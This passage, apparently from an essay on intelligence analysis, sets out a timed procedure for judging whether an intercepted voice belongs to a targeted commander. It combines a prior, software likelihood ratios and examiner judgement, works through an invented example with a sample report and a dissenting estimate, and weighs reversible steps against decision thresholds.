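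| 20–25 | The technician turns the software's score into a likelihood ratio | Tests on voices, fewer on faces |
| 25–35 | The team leader combines the prior and the judgements by a fixed rule | Experiments with photographs |
| 35–45 | Anybody who disagrees gives a name, a probability and a reason | Mostly reasoning |
| 45–60 | The commander receives the report, compares it with the bars and considers reversible steps first | Decision theory |

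The examiner gets the most time because examiners lose much of their advantage when rushed. In the European proficiency test described earlier, they spent an average of 26 minutes on each pair of faces. If only ten minutes remain, a stated prior and a calibrated likelihood ratio are probably more useful than an expert's hurried judgement.

The team leader should combine the software's score with the answer the examiner gave before seeing it. If the agency has never tested its software on similar recordings, the comparison should stop at the quality check, and the report should rest on the other evidence. The team leader should also find out whether a dissent is based on a new fact or only on an impression of the voice.

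A reversible step can be better than either acting or waiting. Following the man does little harm if he is a stranger, reduces the chance of losing him, and may produce a clearer picture. But he may notice, as the CIA feared in Abbottabad.

In an invented case, five men are known to use a phone, and each is equally likely to have made a certain call, so the prior that the caller is Commander A is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. The software gives a ratio of 20 in his favour. The examiner's judgement adds a factor of 2, measured on pairs to which the software gave similar scores. The odds are 1/4 × 20 × 2, or 10 to 1. The report could read:

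> The caller is very likely Commander A (about 91 per cent). Five men are known to use this phone, so we put the probability at 20 per cent before the voice comparison. Software tested on calls from this network favoured A by 20 to 1, and an examiner who had not seen that result also favoured A. We have moderate confidence in this assessment because the call contains only eight seconds of speech. We assume that nobody cloned A's voice; we intercepted the call ourselves and found no sign of cloning. The regional desk officer, J. Smith, puts the probability at 68 per cent because one source places A abroad this week. A second call would probably raise our estimate to about 99 per cent, but it has roughly a one in six chance of lowering the estimate to 50 per cent.

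The desk officer accepts the voice evidence but starts from a prior of 5 per cent, which the same ratios raise to 68 per cent. The commander can see that the dispute is about A's whereabouts, and that checking the source may settle it faster than another voice test. Neither figure meets the 98 per cent threshold for a strike, but both easily justify watching the phone and the house.

Each experiment behind the procedure tested one step, mostly with photographs and with people who were not intelligence analysts. The prior, the bars and the preference for reversible steps follow from probability and decision theory, but a tired team may still estimate the prior and the bars badly. An agency can find out how well its team does by rehearsing the full hour on recordings of known people and comparing the results with those of its usual method.
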